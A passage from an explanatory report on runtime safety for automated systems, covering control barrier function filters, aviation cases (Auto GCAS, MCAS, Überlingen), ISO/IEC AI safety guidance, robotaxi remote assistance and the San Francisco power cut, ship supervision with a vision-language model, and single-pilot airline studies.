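With Simplex, the AI has full control until the monitor takes all of it away. A filter can instead change the AI's command only as far as safety requires. Many filters use a control barrier function, which is a margin h(x) that must never fall below zero. Here *x* is the state of the system, such as its position and speed. At every moment the filter requires

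dh/dt ≥ −γh(x), with γ > 0

This lets the margin shrink, but more and more slowly as it gets smaller. It follows that h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−γt), so a margin that starts above zero stays above zero. The filter then chooses the permitted command *u* that is closest to the AI's command, a calculation that Rober, Jia and How (2026), in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, write in the form

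minimise (u − u_AI)² subject to dh/dt ≥ −γh(x)

For the car, a natural margin is the distance that would be left after an emergency stop:

h = gap − v²/(2a)

Here *v* is the speed and *a* is the braking rate that the designer assumes. The gap shrinks at speed *v*, and an acceleration *u* lengthens the stopping distance at a rate of vu/a. The margin therefore changes at the rate −v − vu/a, and the condition becomes

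u ≤ a(γh/v − 1)

The table applies this to a car doing 20 metres per second at a gap of 60 metres, with γ = 1 per second.

| Assumed braking | Stopping distance | Margin h | What the filter allows now | Gap at which it first slows a car holding its speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 40 m | 20 m | Holding speed | 60 m |
| 4 m/s² | 50 m | 10 m | Braking at 2 m/s² or harder | 70 m |

If the margin reaches zero, the filter commands braking at exactly the assumed rate, which the car can achieve if the assumption is correct. A larger γ makes the filter act later and more sharply. Jäger and colleagues also warn that filters can cause chattering, in which the command jumps rapidly back and forth.

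### The cost of caution

Assuming weaker brakes protects the car when they really are weaker, but it also makes the filter interrupt an AI that was about to brake anyway. Suppose the AI always stops safely and begins braking between 55 and 80 metres from a queue, with every distance equally likely. The filter set for braking at 5 metres per second squared will act before the AI on 20% of approaches, and the one set for 4 will do so on 60%. These interventions are all unnecessary, and a car that brakes for no visible reason may be hit from behind.

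A designer can reduce the number by measuring the road surface instead of always assuming a poor one. Another way is to switch the filter off far from the limit. *Perception-Limited Smooth Safety Filtering* (2025) proposes applying the condition only when the margin is below a threshold. With γ = 0.5, for example, the ordinary filter would begin to slow the car at a gap of 80 metres, while a filter with a 20-metre threshold on the margin would begin at 60 metres. Switching the condition on abruptly at that point would suddenly require braking at 2.5 metres per second squared, so the proposed filter phases it in smoothly.

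A vehicle protected from every collision can still fail to complete its journey. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that most such protection checks local matters, such as whether a manoeuvre stays on the road, and not whether the vehicle can still complete its task with its remaining resources. For a delivery robot this may mean only a late parcel, but a drone that keeps taking safe detours until its battery is empty has a safety problem that its collision filter does not check for.

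### When the measurements or the physics are wrong

The guarantee can fail if the calculation uses the wrong distance or braking figures. If the camera places the lorry 60 metres away when it is really 35 metres away, the filter calculates a margin of 20 metres even though the car can no longer stop in time. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, it needs 67 metres to stop, but both filters in the table would still show a positive margin at 60 metres. Even full braking from there would end in a collision at about 23 km/h. The condition also assumes the margin changes smoothly. If another car pulls out 30 metres ahead, the margin drops at once to −10 metres and the filter can only reduce the damage.

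Rober and colleagues measured how errors in the estimated position and motion affect several filters. They simulated 1,000 flights of a small drone past an obstacle for each filter and error size. A flight timed out if the drone stayed safe but failed to reach its goal.

| Filter | Collisions with small errors | Collisions with errors up to three times as large | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 81.9% | 0% |
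| Standard control barrier function | 0.1% | 17.7% | 0% |
| Command must be safe for every possible state | 0% | 0% | 2–3% |
| Learned correction for the error | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The third filter is so cautious because it needs one command that is safe wherever the drone might be. If the obstacle could be slightly to the left or right, steering round either side could hit it, so the filter rules out both. The filter also took 45 milliseconds to calculate each command, compared with about half a millisecond for the standard filter and 0.57 milliseconds for the learned one.

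The learned filter adds a safety allowance that a neural network calculates from the estimated state and the largest possible error. It performed best, but Rober and colleagues say it has no formal guarantee. It had no collisions in 1,000 simulated flights, but the true collision rate could still be up to about 0.3%, and that limit applies only to conditions like those in the simulation. Using a neural network in the filter also partly defeats the filter's purpose, which is to check the AI with something simpler.

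A further test used a four-legged robot that underestimated how far it had walked by up to 18%. The researchers also shifted its estimated position sideways by 15 centimetres. The robot avoided the obstacles in seven of ten runs with the standard filter and in all ten with the learned one. Three collisions are limited evidence that the learned filter is better. If the filters were equally good, all three collisions would still happen with the standard one about one time in ten.

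In both tests, the robust filters received a limit on how wrong the estimate could be. That limit may be the hardest thing to establish for a learned camera system. The filter can allow for a two-metre error in the lorry's distance, but if the camera fails to recognise the lorry at all, there is no distance estimate from which to calculate a margin. In that case, a second kind of sensor, such as radar, may improve safety more than a better filter.

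### When the person and the protection disagree

A protection system can overrule a person as well as an AI. Aviation has long experience of this. None of the three systems below uses machine learning, but the designer of an AI system must also decide whether the person or the machine has the final say.

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, absorbed in another task or unconscious from high acceleration. These crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths (Weber, 2024, *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*). The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), Lockheed Martin and NASA developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) to prevent them. It locates the aircraft by GPS and compares its projected path with a digital terrain map. At the last instant before a predicted crash, it takes over, rolls the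 aircraft upright and pulls up.

The system waits so long to act that it rarely interferes with a pilot who means to fly low. Air Combat Command, which runs most US fighter units, says it should activate only when required to prevent a collision with the ground. Pilots can override the system. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that in one round of tests, the team flew 141 hours and made about 1,600 automatic recoveries, or one every five minutes.

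The Air Force began fitting the system to F-16s in September 2014. Two F-16 pilots died in crashes of this kind that November and December, when installation was just beginning, but the system saved two others within four months, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The magazine's *Fruits of Labor* describes a later case in which the system rolled an aircraft upright after its pilot, from an allied country, lost consciousness during a training manoeuvre and could not have responded to a warning.

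AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* counts 13 pilots. AFRL also says the system can prevent 98% of ground collisions, which would avert nearly three-quarters of all F-16 pilot deaths. These figures come from the developers and don't include how often the system pulled up needlessly. Even a sceptic should accept most of the saves, though, because an unconscious pilot heading for the ground has little to lose from an automatic pull-up.

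### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward, which tended to raise the nose in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too large, MCAS lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface on the tail.

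MCAS took the angle of attack from one sensor, although the aircraft had two. Boeing originally designed it to move the stabiliser by 0.6 degrees, but later raised this to 2.5 degrees. It could also act again five seconds after the pilots had corrected it, for as long as the reading stayed high. Pulling back on the control column stopped other automatic nose-down movements of the stabiliser, but not MCAS. Boeing left the system out of the pilots' manual.

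On 29 October 2018, a wrongly calibrated sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly lowered the nose, and the captain countered it more than 20 times. He then handed the controls to the first officer, whose corrections were too small. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The evening before, another crew had experienced the same fault on the same aircraft, cut off power to the stabiliser's motor and flown on to their destination.

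After the crash, Boeing and the US regulator reminded pilots of those cut-out switches. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 used them on 10 March 2019, when a sensor failed shortly after take-off. But the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the manual wheel against the force of the air on the tail. They apparently switched the motor back on, and MCAS lowered the nose again. All 157 people on board died.

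Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to an unexpected movement of the stabiliser within about four seconds. A US House committee found in 2020 that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the result catastrophic. The revised MCAS, which the regulator approved in November 2020, compares both sensors and does nothing if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too large, and pilots can always counter it with the control column.

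### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev carrying 69 people, most of them children, and a Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots were flying at the same altitude on crossing paths over southern Germany. Both had TCAS, a collision-avoidance system. The units on two aircraft exchange signals so that one crew gets an advisory to climb and the other gets one to descend. The pilots have to fly the manoeuvre themselves.

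One air traffic controller in Zurich was working at two desks while his colleague rested. Maintenance work had disabled the visual conflict warning on his screen. It had also disabled the main telephone lines, so controllers in Karlsruhe who saw the danger could not reach him. He noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend.

Seven seconds later, TCAS advised the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend. The 757's crew followed this advice, but the Tupolev's crew kept descending. The controller, who could not see the TCAS advice on his screen, repeated his instruction. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after the first advice to climb or descend, and all 71 people on board died.

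The German accident investigators concluded in 2004 that the controller had acted too late and that the Tupolev's crew had descended against the advice of TCAS. They also found the international rules incomplete and partly contradictory, and the Tupolev's manual described TCAS as an additional aid. The aircraft would probably have stayed apart if both crews had followed TCAS, or if both had followed the controller, who had asked only one of them to descend. International rules now require pilots to follow TCAS even if a controller says otherwise.

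### What differed

| | Auto GCAS | Original MCAS | TCAS at Überlingen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of information | GPS position and a stored terrain map | One of two available sensors | Signals exchanged by the two aircraft |
| Authority | A brief recovery at the last instant | Repeated movements with no overall limit | Advice only |
| What the pilots knew | What the system does and when | Nothing, before the first crash | What it advised, but with unclear rules on priority |
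| Override | Available during the recovery | Cut-out switches, then a wheel that could be too heavy to turn | None needed |

MCAS had weaknesses in every row, so the two crashes cannot show which weakness mattered most. But they do show that telling pilots about an override is not enough, because the Ethiopian crew found the right switches and then were not strong enough to do the task this left them. Designers should therefore test whether a person can operate the system after overriding the automation, in the worst conditions where they might have to.

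These cases do not support a general rule that either the person or the machine should prevail. Letting Auto GCAS overrule the pilot is well justified because it acts only when waiting any longer would probably be fatal, and then gives control back. Overruling the driver is less justified for a braking filter that acts at 70 metres when the car could still stop from 40, so the driver should be able to override it more easily. At Überlingen, having everyone follow the same source mattered more than which source had priority. Which source to follow has to be settled before an emergency, and the same is true for two robots or ships whose protection systems coordinate their movements.

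### International guidance on limits and control

The main international guidance on AI in safety systems is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024). It is a technical report, so it describes methods without setting requirements. It covers using non-AI safety functions to protect AI-controlled equipment, and notes that some existing safety standards explicitly forbid AI in safety functions. Flehmig and colleagues summarise its three suggestions for the system around the AI: a non-AI backup, a supervisor that keeps actions within a safe range, and several AI models whose outputs the system compares or combines. The first two correspond closely to Simplex and safety filters.

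TR 5469 also classifies AI by its relation to the safety function. The examples here apply its levels to a chemical plant.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, and able to make its decisions automatically | A learned model that triggers the emergency shutdown |
| A2 | Part of that system, but unable to make its decisions automatically | A model that diagnoses faults in the shutdown's sensors |
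| B1 and B2 | Used only to develop the system, with or without automated decisions | A tool that helps engineers design the shutdown |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | A controller that changes how often the shutdown has to act |
| D | Outside it, and separated well enough to have no effect on it | A program that forecasts energy prices |

Flehmig and colleagues place their hydrogen forecaster at level D because the shutdown works independently of it. Level C seems a better fit. ISO/IEC's example of level C is an AI technique that increases or decreases how often a safety system has to act, and the forecaster's purpose is to make emergency shutdowns rarer. The controller at Yokkaichi also seems to belong at level C, since a poorly performing version could set off the interlocks more often. A company that claims level D for a controller should have to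 show that this cannot happen.

A second document, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (TS 8200, 2024), gives two conditions for controlling an AI system. The system must show its state to the controller, and it must accept and carry out the controller's instructions. The controller may be a person or another external agent, which would include a Simplex monitor. A system that cannot receive or carry out instructions, for example because it has lost its communication link, is in an "out of control state". TS 8200 treats controllability as a technical precondition for human oversight, which some laws require.

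TS 8200 also separates safety from working as specified. A system can be safe even when it fails to do its job, and meeting its specification doesn't make it safe. MCAS lowered the aircraft's nose as its designers intended, but it was unsafe because it did so in response to a false reading. A test that only compares software with its specification would miss such a fault.

Neither document has a published successor yet. ISO/IEC list no replacement for the 2024 edition of TS 8200, but they are preparing a new series, TS 22440, to follow TR 5469. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body DIN, the first part of the series will set requirements, which will cover non-AI safety functions that protect systems using AI. The draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* contains examples. Its comment period closed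 in April 2026, and Flehmig and colleagues still described the standard as under development in October. For now, a company that puts a conventional shutdown around a learned controller must justify this arrangement under general safety standards, with TR 5469 as advice.

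## Supervising many machines from a distance

A driverless car that can stop safely by itself may still need a person to tell it how to continue. Because nobody is on board, that person works in a control centre and usually serves many vehicles. The work takes three forms, which place different demands on the communication link and the operator.

| | What the person does | What the link must provide | What the person needs |
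|---|---|---|---|
| Remote driving | Steers and brakes in real time | Continuous video and commands with a short, steady delay | Driving skill and full attention to one vehicle |
| Remote assistance | Answers a question or suggests a path when the machine asks | Images and short messages; a delay of seconds is acceptable if the machine is safe while it waits | The ability to understand an unfamiliar scene quickly |
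| Fleet monitoring | Watches many machines and decides when to step in | Regular status data from every machine, with video on request | Sustained attention and a way to tell which machine needs help first |

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on seven American companies, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car at 50 km/h travels about 4 metres in that time. The companies' average one-way delays ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, and a remote driver has to wait both for the picture to arrive and for the command to travel back.

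Most of the companies rule out remote driving. Tesla allows it as a last resort, according to its letter to Senator Markey. An operator can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities, has a tool that moves a stopped car onto the shoulder at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 it had used the tool only in training.

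No research or federal standard has established how much delay makes remote assistance dangerous. Waymo's median one-way delay is 150 milliseconds from its American centres and 250 milliseconds from the Philippines, where about half its assistants work. The extra tenth of a second matters little in an exchange that takes several seconds, though Markey's office regards it as a risk. Knowledge of American traffic rules may matter more. The assistants in the Philippines hold Philippine driving licences, although Waymo trains them in the traffic rules that apply where its cars drive.

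All seven companies told Markey's office that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after an assistant gave the car wrong information. A car can reject a suggested path that would hit a cyclist if its sensors detect the cyclist, but it is less likely to reject a wrong answer to a question it could not resolve itself.

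### How many machines one person can serve

Engineers call the number of machines that one person can serve the fan-out. To estimate it, let *N* be the average time a machine runs unattended and *I* the average time each intervention takes. Each machine needs the person for *I* out of every *N + I*, so

fan-out = (N + I)/I = N/I + 1

A vehicle that runs for 59.5 minutes and then needs 30 seconds of help has a fan-out of 120. A remotely driven vehicle has no unattended time, so its fan-out is 1. The intervention time has to include the time the operator takes to understand the scene as well as to answer. If understanding the scene adds 30 seconds, the fan-out falls to about 60.

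This estimate is an upper limit, because it assumes that each machine asks for help just as the person finishes with the previous one. In an illustrative fleet, 1,000 vehicles each make one 30-second request an hour. Twelve assistants can answer 1,440 requests an hour, 44% more than the average demand. If the requests arrive at random and vary in length, some will still have to wait. The table uses standard queueing formulas, which assume exponentially distributed handling times.

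| Arrangement | Requests that wait | Average wait for those requests |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve assistants share one queue | 18% | 8 seconds |
| Each assistant serves a separate group of 83 vehicles | 69% | 98 seconds |

Sharing a queue helps because one assistant can answer while another is busy. Waymo does this by returning assistants to a general pool after each request.

Pooling helps much less when many vehicles need help for the same reason. Suppose a power cut raises requests to 5,000 an hour. The assistants can still answer only 1,440, so the backlog grows by 3,560 an hour. After an hour, a new request would wait almost two and a half hours.

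In practice, a car makes no new requests while it waits, so the queue would level off. If each moving car sent five requests an hour, about 288 cars would be moving and 712 would be stopped at any moment. Each stop would last about half an hour. Once the power returned and requests fell to their normal rate, the assistants would need almost another hour to clear the queue.

### The San Francisco power cut

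On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights failed across the city. Waymo's account of the day, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, explains that the company's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. But they sometimes asked an assistant to confirm that this was the safest choice.

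The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage caused a spike in confirmation requests, and the resulting backlog delayed some answers. Waymo acknowledged that these delays added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. As the outage continued and officials urged residents to stay off the roads, the company suspended its service, had its cars pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. It resumed service a day later.

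The city gave a more serious account at a hearing on 2 March 2026. According to SFCTA, the county's transport authority, more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. That would be more than half of Waymo's fleet at the time across all five of its metropolitan areas, so the figure may count some cars more than once. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and the city's first responders moved at least two of them. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

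City staff also had trouble reaching Waymo. *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from the senator's office, mentions reported delays of up to 53 minutes for responders seeking help. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in assistance requests had also slowed answers on its emergency hotline. The overload therefore stranded cars and made it harder for responders to get them moved.

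Waymo apologised at the hearing but would not tell the supervisors how long its cars had blocked traffic, how many vehicles it had for each assistant, or when it would increase its capacity.

The 7,000 crossings alone seem too few to explain the backlog. If every one had needed a 30-second confirmation, the work would have taken 58 hours in total, or about 50 minutes for the 70 or so assistants that Waymo had on duty two months later. Perhaps the requests came in short bursts or took much longer than 30 seconds. Many may also have come from cars that were stuck and never crossed. Each assistant can handle only the types of request they are certified for, so fewer than 70 may have been available.

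Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, suggested in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor management of the queue of requests might have made the delays worse. He had seen companies with inadequate systems for sorting and assigning requests when they exceed capacity. He also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Answering the oldest request first may achieve nothing if that car is at the back of a line of blocked cars. The assistants need to know which car to free first, which is difficult if the software treats every car separately.

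Smith also questions whether a car that pauses in a traffic lane to wait for help has reached a proper fallback state. If a human driver would not stop there, he says, the system arguably belongs at Level 3, where a person must be ready to take over, rather than Level 4, where the system provides its own fallback.

Two other specialists wanted stricter regulation, according to *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, a Reuters report carried by Insurance Journal. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for federal rules that guarantee backup remote staff in a catastrophic failure. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University wanted companies to prove their cars could cope with an earthquake. Both thought fleets above a certain size should need additional permits.

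Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. It said it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution in its early days and was adapting them to its current scale. By the hearing, it had also adjusted the driving software, given hotline staff more training and created a system for prioritising problems.

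### Asking less, staffing for peaks or stopping safely

Waymo's main remedy was to have its cars send fewer requests for help. This reduces the assistants' workload when it matters most, but it also removes a check. If assistants would have corrected one dangerous crossing in 10,000, dropping the check for 7,000 crossings would let through 0.7 errors on average. That risk may be acceptable if it avoids blocking ambulances, but only Waymo has the data to estimate it. Information about an outage can also be wrong, and every car that receives it may then make the same mistake.

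A company can instead employ enough assistants to handle peak demand. In the queue example, keeping up with 5,000 requests an hour would take 42 assistants, and 30 of them would have little to do on an ordinary day. A company that operates in several cities can share assistants among them, which works for a local power cut but not for a software fault that affects every city. Calling people in from home may be too slow, because in the example the queue would reach 92% of its final size within half an hour.

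The third choice is to make sure that a vehicle can stop safely if nobody answers. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes driverless trucks that make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if an assistant does not respond. This is harder for hundreds of taxis in a crowded city, because many cars looking for kerb space in the same district can block the street and each other.

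A safe stop should still come first, because no company can be sure how large the worst peak in requests for help will be. Reducing the number of requests and employing more assistants make these stops less frequent. The company can also take cars off the road before they get stuck waiting for help. In the example, 12 assistants can support only 288 cars during the power cut, so the company should stop accepting trips early and park most of the other cars while traffic is still moving. Waymo did suspend its service, but only after congestion had built up.

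### Robotaxi staffing and rules

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is one for every 43 vehicles, although some would have been charging or parked. The company says its assistants respond to requests and do not monitor cars continuously. The requests range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. Most of the time, the car resolves the problem itself before an assistant replies.

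None of the seven companies told Markey's office how often people help their vehicles, but Waymo's other figures put an upper limit on the average time spent helping per ride. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week. Divided among 400,000 weekly rides, this comes to less than two minutes a ride, including the time assistants spend waiting for requests. The cars therefore drive themselves for most of the average trip, but this average can't be used to predict how the company would cope with another citywide outage. Nusca (2026) reports in *What California regulators want from Waymo* that by November, Waymo was providing more than half a million rides a week on surface streets.

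The original version of California's Senate Bill 1246 would have required one remote driver or assistant for every three vehicles. An amendment described in the California Legislature's *SB 1246* loosened this to one for every five. A fleet of 3,000 would have needed 1,000 people on duty under the first ratio and 600 under the second. The Reason Foundation objected in *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* that a fixed ratio ignores how often vehicles request help. The fan-out formula supports this objection, since a vehicle that requests help once a day needs far less staff time than one that does so every ten minutes. But a ratio based on the average number of requests would also fail in a power cut.

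CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026) summarises the final law and mentions no ratio of remote staff to cars. From July 2028, companies will need enough communications capacity for the most remote sessions they may have at once. They must send technicians immediately to crashes and other incidents. In a fleetwide emergency that may create a traffic hazard or impede emergency services, they must also tell the local authorities where their cars are. Remote drivers will have to work in the United States and hold a licence valid in California.

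The communications requirement addresses only part of the problem, because a good connection is little use if no assistant is free. The law also lets cities seek penalties when a car obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes. *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (IBTimes UK, 2026) puts these penalties at up to $10,000. The penalties give companies a reason to plan for peaks in demand without prescribing how.

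Lawmakers also had to decide what counts as a fleetwide emergency. In *SB 1246* (2026), an analysis of the bill's June version, the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance warned that the bill's definition could cover an incident affecting only several vehicles. Companies might then send emergency services so many notices about minor problems that responders would have less time for serious ones.

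Other rules apply sooner. In *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced regulations in 2026 that require remote staff to meet licensing and training standards and allow the DMV to limit a company's fleet size or where it operates. The regulations also require companies to respond to first responders' calls within 30 seconds. According to Automotive Fleet, companies have two minutes to direct their cars to leave an emergency zone after officials declare one. Waymo would have missed the 30-second deadline by a wide margin if it had applied in December 2025.

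On 11 November 2026, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had driven into an active construction closure and another had tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic. Nusca reports that the company then paused driverless freeway trips in all its markets. More assistants might not have prevented these incidents, because an assistant who only answers requests can't correct a car that misreads a closure and doesn't request help.

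### Ships supervised from shore

Shore control centres mostly assign one operator to each vessel, although companies hope that one person or a small team will eventually supervise many. In *Foundation models on the bridge*, Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025) knew of no published demonstration that one operator could supervise several vessels well in realistic conditions. They cite a 2024 experiment in which operators performed worse with three vessels than with one. How well the operators took over also differed materially depending on whether they had 20 or 60 seconds to respond.

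Ships usually move more slowly than cars, but their operators may need longer to understand the situation. Early experiments with highly automated inland vessels suggest takeover times of more than 20 seconds even in simple scenarios. A survey about merchant ships suggests several minutes, including the walk to the controls.

Long interventions make simultaneous alerts more likely. Suppose an operator supervises three ships, each of which raises one alert an hour at random, and each alert takes five minutes to handle. The fan-out formula gives a limit of 12 ships, but even with three, there is about a 15% chance that another ship will need help while the operator is handling the first alert. If the second ship has only 60 seconds before it is in danger, it will need to protect itself.

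A 2024 draft of the International Maritime Organization's code for autonomous ships requires a ship to detect when conditions exceed those it was designed for, enter a predefined fallback state and notify the operator. The operator must be able to override the ship at any time, and the ship may not change the voyage plan without approval.

Ordinary collision-avoidance software can calculate a path around an obstacle, but it does not recognise that a flag on a buoy may mean divers are in the water. Christensen and colleagues therefore tested using a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, to choose a fallback manoeuvre. Their system identifies the water in a camera image and draws up to 15 short, numbered paths across it. The model picks one path or chooses to hold position, and gives a brief reason. Conventional software then steers the vessel, and the operator can take over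 with a joystick. Limiting the model to this list prevents it from generating a path across land, but also rules out any safe route outside the camera's view.

The researchers compared the choices with human judgements of 40 harbour scenes, which showed fires, diving flags, people overboard or warning signs. At least 11 people rated each scene.

| Method | Choice acceptable to the raters | Choice among the raters' best |
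|---|---|---|
| Best-performing vision-language model | 68% | 48% |
| Always hold position | 45% | 38% |
| Always take the path furthest to starboard | 50% | 13% |

The model did better than the fixed rules, but the raters found almost a third of its choices unacceptable. Its advantage is also uncertain because there were only 40 scenes. The 95% interval for its share of acceptable choices was 52% to 80%, compared with 31% to 60% for holding position. The models date from 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

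Models were better at describing hazards than at choosing a path, and they often missed small diving flags. In a simulation of the ten fire scenes, compared with holding position, the chosen path left the vessel an average of 0.3 metres closer to the fire after ten seconds but 3.5 metres further away after a minute.

Christensen and colleagues then tried the system on a real vessel. In each of five runs past a diving flag, they raised the alert by hand. The model took about 30 seconds to choose a path, and the vessel began to follow it. An operator on shore then took control and brought the vessel to the dock. The trial showed that the whole sequence could work on the water, but a ship at 10 knots would travel about 150 metres in 30 seconds, so it would have to slow down or hold position first. Some of the faster models responded in under ten seconds and were almost as good at interpreting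 the scenes.

The same five sessions served as a study of the operators, who wanted the display to show at all times whether they or the automation had control. They also preferred short messages, with hazards marked on the camera view so that they did not have to keep looking back and forth between it and a map. These suggestions are useful, but five sessions with one vessel and one kind of hazard cannot establish whether such a display would help someone supervise several ships.

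An operator supervising several ships will tend to look at whichever one raises an alert, and may not notice that another has misclassified a diving flag as an ordinary buoy without raising an alert. The automatic alert would therefore need as much testing as the manoeuvre. Christensen and colleagues ran only a small check of their alert and left a full test of its misses and false alarms to future work.

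## Deciding whether the human can be taken out

If a ship has to protect itself whenever its supervisor is busy, its owner may reasonably ask whether it needs a supervisor. Regulators often apply a test of equivalent safety, which requires the system without the person to be at least as safe as the present one. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) applies this test to proposals to fly airliners with fewer pilots.

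The designer first lists every task the person does, then shows that something else can do each one equally well. A job description is a poor source for the list because it leaves out tasks that nobody thought to write down. For example, a taxi driver also notices that a passenger has collapsed, waits until a frail customer is safely on the pavement, and reverses when a firefighter waves. Designers are more likely to find such tasks by watching people work and studying incidents that ended well.

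The second step compares the overall safety of the two systems. A robotaxi may understand a firefighter's gestures less well than a driver does, but it never drives drunk. Requiring it to match the driver at every task could rule out a change that saves lives overall. The first step is still necessary, because accident statistics take years to show that a rare task is no longer being done. A person who does not meet the condition λd > w is a poor supervisor of the machine, but may still be doing another important task on the list.

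### One pilot at the controls during cruise

EU rules require two pilots at the controls of every commercial jet, and of any other commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during cruise while the other sleeps, which they call extended minimum-crew operations (eMCOs). *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025), written for EASA, assesses whether this could be as safe as keeping two pilots at the controls.

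The researchers started from a risk framework that describes what two pilots do now under four headings: coordinating the flight, moving the aircraft, managing its path and handling contingencies. They then asked what would change with one pilot in scenarios ranging from a radio call to an engine failure. They drew on earlier research, interviews with industry, a survey of European pilots and two simulator experiments. One experiment, in an Airbus A320 simulator, examined sleep, fatigue and boredom. The other, in an A350 simulator, examined normal flight and system failures. The trial arrangement gave the resting pilot 150 minutes away from the controls, including time to wake up, recover and hear a briefing.

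| What the second pilot does | Possible replacement | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Notices that a colleague is ill or asleep | Sensors, a button the pilot must press, visits by cabin crew | No single instrument detects every kind of incapacitation |
| Checks decisions and actions | Software for predictable tasks, and self-checking | No replacement for all tasks |
| Shares the work in an emergency | More automation, and waking the other pilot | Workload could become high in a complex failure, but varied between crews |
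| Provides company | Contact with cabin crew | Pilots flying alone reported boredom, and 80% of crews reported high fatigue |
| Takes over during toilet breaks | None while the other pilot sleeps | Healthy pilots average little more than two hours between breaks |

The last two tasks are easy to leave off a list of flying duties. They matter because several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep while alone, and because a pilot who cannot wait for the toilet may have to hand over to someone who has just woken up.

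People think less clearly just after waking, an effect called sleep inertia. Citing earlier research, Rutten and colleagues say it can last up to 35 minutes, during which an airliner at 900 km/h would cover 525 km. Their A320 experiment found no effect of sleep inertia on crew performance, and crews handled an engine fire equally well with and without an interrupted rest. But the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began, so the experiment did not test the hardest case, an emergency that begins while that pilot is still asleep.

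The trial procedure barred the resting pilot from acting or joining in decisions for 15 minutes after waking. Most participants found this difficult to follow, and some thought it unrealistic, especially for a captain who wakes to an emergency. Some emergencies would also require a response in less than 15 minutes. After a rapid loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, a person typically has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. In that time, a sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand the danger and put on a mask.

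### Detecting a failing pilot and catching a mistake

In a 1971 simulation of subtle incapacitation, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice that something was wrong with their colleague, with a range from 30 seconds to four minutes. Rutten and colleagues use this as the benchmark for any replacement for the second pilot. If a member of the cabin crew visited every 15 minutes and always recognised the problem, the average delay would be seven and a half minutes. A cargo aircraft may have no cabin crew. Software could look for illogical inputs from the pilot, but a pilot may not need to touch the controls for long periods during cruise.

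*Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025), a companion study, gives more detail about the survey. About 4,160 respondents provided information on incapacitation or impairment. On average, they had noticed subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours, which is equivalent to about one in 200 rest periods of 150 minutes. The survey did not define "subtle", and the answers probably include ordinary tiredness, so this rate is a poor estimate of how often a pilot becomes unable to fly. But it suggests that pilots often monitor each other in ways that never appear in accident records.

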